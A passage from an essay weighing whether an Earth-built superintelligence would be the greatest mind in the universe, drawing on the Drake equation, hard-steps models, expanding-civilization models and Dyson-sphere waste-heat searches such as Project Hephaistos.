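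Suppose a civilization takes 300 years to get from radio to thinking machines, and that new civilizations appear at a steady rate and each lasts a million years. At any given time, only 0.03% of them would be at that stage, as we are. But if civilizations typically last only 500 years, 60% of them would be. The argument therefore depends heavily on how long civilizations last, and our own century or so of radio is the only data we have. Dick admits that his case for long lifetimes is less certain than a rigorous deduction. He cites estimates that an asteroid or comet big enough to make civilization collapse hits Earth about every 300,000 years, though a civilization that had spread into space might survive this.

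Some civilizations might also decide not to build such machines, but a single older civilization that did would be enough to refute the claim about all minds.

The popular belief that a civilization like ours could suddenly produce a superintelligence fits poorly with the popular belief that it would be the most intelligent entity in the universe. The easier it is to produce one, the likelier it is that any older civilization has already done so, so ours would be the first only if we are alone or unusually early. An older machine would also have had far longer to collect energy and improve itself. If superintelligence is very hard to build, older civilizations might not have managed it, but then we might not manage it soon either.

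### Guesses and ranges in the Drake equation

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues about extraterrestrials, "Where are they?" By most estimates, settling the whole galaxy would take around ten million years, which is very short compared with the galaxy's age. If even a few civilizations had started long ago, we should see some sign of them.

The usual way to estimate how many civilizations there are is an equation by the astronomer Frank Drake:

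N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

- N is the number of civilizations in our galaxy that we could detect.
- R\* is the number of suitable stars that form each year.
- f_p is the share of those stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of them.
- f_l is the share of habitable planets where life begins.
- f_i is the share of living planets where intelligence evolves.
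- f_c is the share of intelligent species that become detectable.
- L is the number of years for which they stay detectable.

People usually estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy by making a single guess for each factor and multiplying. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this creates a paradox where none exists. Their toy example has nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting all nine to the middle value of 0.1 gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we instead draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21% of cases. The average is still 100 civilizations, but much of it comes from a few draws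 with very large numbers, while in many other draws several low factors bring the expected number close to zero.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues replace every guess with a range. For example, L can be anything from 100 years to 10 billion years, with each power of ten equally likely. The range for the origin of life is by far the widest, because nobody knows how chemistry first produced a living cell, and small changes in the assumptions can lengthen the expected wait by an enormous factor. For the logarithm of the rate, they use a bell curve centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

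The resulting average for N is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. Sandberg and colleagues then work out how much several kinds of negative evidence should change the probabilities:

| Evidence | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
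| No galaxy-wide civilization in a large survey | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

These probabilities depend a lot on the width of the bell curve. With a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, there is about a one-in-three chance that life begins on fewer than one in 10²⁰ habitable planets. With a standard deviation of five, that chance is about one in 30,000. The choice of 50 is a judgement. However, Sandberg and colleagues also tried mixing other researchers' published guesses for each factor. This gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, so it is quite plausible under either method that we are alone in the galaxy.

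The last row of the table also requires assuming that civilizations able to settle the galaxy would usually do so and that we would notice. Listening to nearby stars, by contrast, has hardly changed the odds.

### Hard steps in evolution

Dick's timetable assumes that five billion years is a normal time for intelligence to take. The physicist Brandon Carter gave a reason to doubt this in 1983. The history of life on Earth spans about four billion years, and the Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in about another billion. So intelligence took most of the time available. Carter's argument goes roughly like this:

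1. The time that evolution typically needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if they were similar.
2. If evolution typically needed much less time, we should have appeared early in Earth's history.
3. So it probably needs much more time, and most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.
4. Only the lucky exceptions have anyone to ask the question, and on those planets intelligence will usually appear late.

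Carter attributes the delay to *hard steps*, which his later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as steps that are unlikely to happen within the time available. Common suggestions are the origin of life and the origin of complex cells. If *n* hard steps must happen in order, the chance that all have happened by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ. On planets where all the steps happen, the last one comes on average after *n*/(*n* + 1) of the available time. With four steps and five billion years available, the average is four billion years, which fits Earth well.

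The timing of the steps that led to intelligence on Earth shows very little about how rare intelligence is. If there are four steps and each typically takes 100 billion years, about one planet in four million would complete them all in five billion years. If each takes 1,000 billion years, about one planet in 38 billion would. The steps would be spaced in almost the same way on the successful planets in both cases, so we can't tell from Earth's history which is right. In the first case, a galaxy with billions of habitable planets would have produced hundreds or thousands of intelligent species. In the second, we would probably be alone in the galaxy, though not in the observable universe.

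In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Daniel Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They propose that Earth's environment determined when each step could happen, and that each might have followed fairly reliably once conditions allowed it. Complex animals, for example, need oxygen, and the air contained too little of it for most of Earth's history. A step that seems to have happened only once wasn't necessarily improbable, because the first species to take it may have left no room for others, or species that took it later may have died out without leaving a trace.

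Mills and colleagues don't claim that human beings were inevitable, only that something like us was more predictable than Carter thought. Their account still depends on Carter's coincidence, since the changes in Earth's chemistry happened to take about as long as the Sun would keep the planet habitable. But a coincidence within a factor of two or so isn't very surprising, and it may be easier to believe than a long series of lucky events. Learning how many other planets have oxygen-rich air would help test their account. If they are right and life begins easily, many civilizations should be older than ours, which would make Dick's argument much stronger.

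### Expanding civilizations

Hard steps also make it seem odd that we appeared so early in cosmic history. Some small stars last for trillions of years. With four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable 100 times as long as Earth has up to 100⁴, or 100 million, times Earth's chance of producing intelligence. Most intelligent life should therefore appear in the very distant future. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) calculate that more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable for more than 50 billion years.

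Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that civilizations like ours can appear only before *loud* civilizations fill the universe. Loud civilizations expand at high speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilizations from developing there. From this model, Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

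Greater minds might exist elsewhere without our seeing them, because a civilization that expands at almost the speed of light arrives soon after we can first see it. If one started a billion light-years away and spread at 90% of the speed of light, its first light would reach us after a billion years and its ships after 1.11 billion, ignoring the expansion of space. We would see no sign of it for nine tenths of the time between its start and its arrival.

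So being early doesn't necessarily mean being first. Thousands of civilizations could have arisen before ours even if nearly all are still to come. If Hanson and colleagues are right, other civilizations have already taken over much of the universe, and they probably have greater minds than anything on Earth. But their model assumes that we will become loud and that our place in the order of loud civilizations is random. It also depends on small stars having planets that stay suitable for life for a very long time. If they don't, we are not as early as we seem, and our timing needs less explanation.

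The model better supports the weaker claim that a machine would be the greatest mind in our own galaxy. If loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, we can expect even one other quiet civilization in the galaxy's whole history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations ever become loud.

### Looking for the heat of a Dyson sphere

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for civilizations by their waste heat, a method that can find even those with no wish to communicate. A civilization that needed a great deal of energy might surround its star with a swarm of solar collectors, now known as a *Dyson sphere*. The collectors would dim the star's visible light and eventually release the energy they captured as heat, which telescopes could see as extra infrared light.

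*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), the best-known recent search for Dyson spheres, started with about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. The researchers compared the brightness of those with clear long-wavelength infrared readings to 220,745 models of a star with a partial Dyson sphere. The modelled spheres had temperatures of 100 to 700 kelvin and blocked at least a tenth of the star's light. After removing stars in dusty clouds, faint signals and obvious blends with other objects, the researchers had seven candidates, labelled A to G, all of them red dwarfs (small, dim stars). The project later added three more candidates.

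The follow-up has gone badly for the candidates. The infrared survey had blurry images, so a dusty galaxy far behind a star could look like heat from the star itself. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked whether the infrared light really came from the position of each star. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, then examined candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope:

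| Candidate | What follow-up found |
|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images show a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star |
| G | Radio observations show an active galaxy behind the star |
| B, C | Older images show significant contamination |
| A | A nearby radio source suggests contamination |
| F, H, J | There is marginal evidence of contamination |
| I | There is no obvious sign of contamination |

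Closer observation may rule out candidate I too. Ren and colleagues had found no obvious problem with candidate D before Webb observations revealed a galaxy there. A real Dyson sphere at the temperature inferred for D and E would be far too close to its star to appear as a separate object in Webb observations.

Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the original search underestimated the problem. The chance that a suitable galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of any given star is about 1.2 in 100,000. Suazo and colleagues multiplied this by the roughly 200,000 stars detected at the longer infrared wavelengths and got between two and three chance alignments. But a faint star might be in that group only because a galaxy behind it made it look brighter. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments. That number is too high, since other checks would have excluded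 many of them, but Zackrisson and colleagues think dusty galaxies could well explain every candidate.

*Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) reports that if all seven original candidates are false, at most 6.7 in ten million stars have a detectable swarm now, with 95% confidence. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that limit still allows up to 67,000 detectable swarms, and one would be enough to power a mind far beyond ours.

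Other searches look at whole galaxies, where a civilization that had spread to many stars would produce a lot of heat. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies. They tested their method by adding simulated swarms to the data. The method could detect swarms that captured only 4 to 5% of the starlight in galaxies that form few new stars. They found no swarms and concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight.

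The limit is this weak because the sample is small. When a search of *N* objects finds nothing, the 95% limit is about 3/*N*, which for 129 galaxies is 2.3% even if detection is perfect. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses a much larger sample of about 20,000 galaxies. But Curtis and colleagues object that it excludes galaxies whose infrared colours resemble those of active black holes or bursts of star formation, where a civilization might exist and its waste heat would be hardest to recognize.

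### Minds that the searches would miss

Project Hephaistos could detect only enormous users of energy. A tenth of the Sun's output is about two trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and a tenth of a dim red dwarf's output is still tens of billions of times as much. A superintelligence doesn't need nearly that much power. By the earlier estimates, one gigawatt at the physical limit of efficiency could support as much computation as trillions of human brains perform, and no existing telescope could detect a gigawatt of heat on a planet around another star.

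An efficient civilization might also be too cold to find. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and a machine in deep space, unlike one on Earth, can cool itself by radiating heat into the cold sky. A colder machine needs a larger surface to shed the same heat, because a surface at 30 kelvin radiates only a ten-thousandth as much per square metre as one at 300 kelvin. According to *Slysh haloes* (2026), a civilization short of building material would keep its collectors fairly warm, while one that wanted the most computation from a limited supply of energy would run much colder. The colder civilization's heat would appear at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio, where the searches by Suazo and Curtis can't detect it.

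The Hephaistos limit would still hold if every star had a swarm at some point in ten billion years, as long as each swarm lasted less than about 6,700 years. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* suggests looking for tiny grains from broken-up swarms in lunar soil, which could preserve evidence for much longer. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that radio signals like humanity's ordinary ones fade beyond detection after about 60 light-years. In *Don't Blink*, Koberlein describes a calculation by the astronomer Michael Garrett in which technology changes so fast that we could detect a civilization for only a decade or two before it moved on to something we don't know how to look for.

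Civilizations may also avoid attention. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that those that advertise themselves may tend to die out, and that the rest may choose to be discreet. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could even spread between stars with little visible sign. Sandberg and colleagues make the good objection that such explanations must apply to almost every civilization. If there were a million civilizations and 99% of them hid, we should still see signs of the other 10,000. But this objection works only if civilizations are numerous, because if the galaxy contained only three, it wouldn't be surprising for all of them to be quiet.

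### What the silence supports

The silence doesn't affect the claim about Earth as a whole or the claim about known minds, although discovering a greater mind elsewhere would make the second claim false.

The silence supports the claim about all minds only to the extent that an older superintelligence would be visible. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that one exists in our galaxy. If it would have a 90% chance of leaving signs that we would have noticed by now, the silence lowers the probability that it exists to about 9%. If the chance of such signs is only 10%, the probability falls only to about 47%. People who expect superintelligence to fill the galaxy with machines should therefore be fairly confident that no older one exists here, while those who expect it to stay small, cold or hidden have learned almost nothing from the searches.

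Neither side of the debate has much evidence about distant galaxies. If a civilization appeared two billion years ago in a galaxy three billion light-years away, the earliest light from it won't reach us for about another billion years. No search from Earth could therefore confirm that a superintelligence was the most intelligent entity in the whole universe, although discovering a single greater mind could refute the claim.
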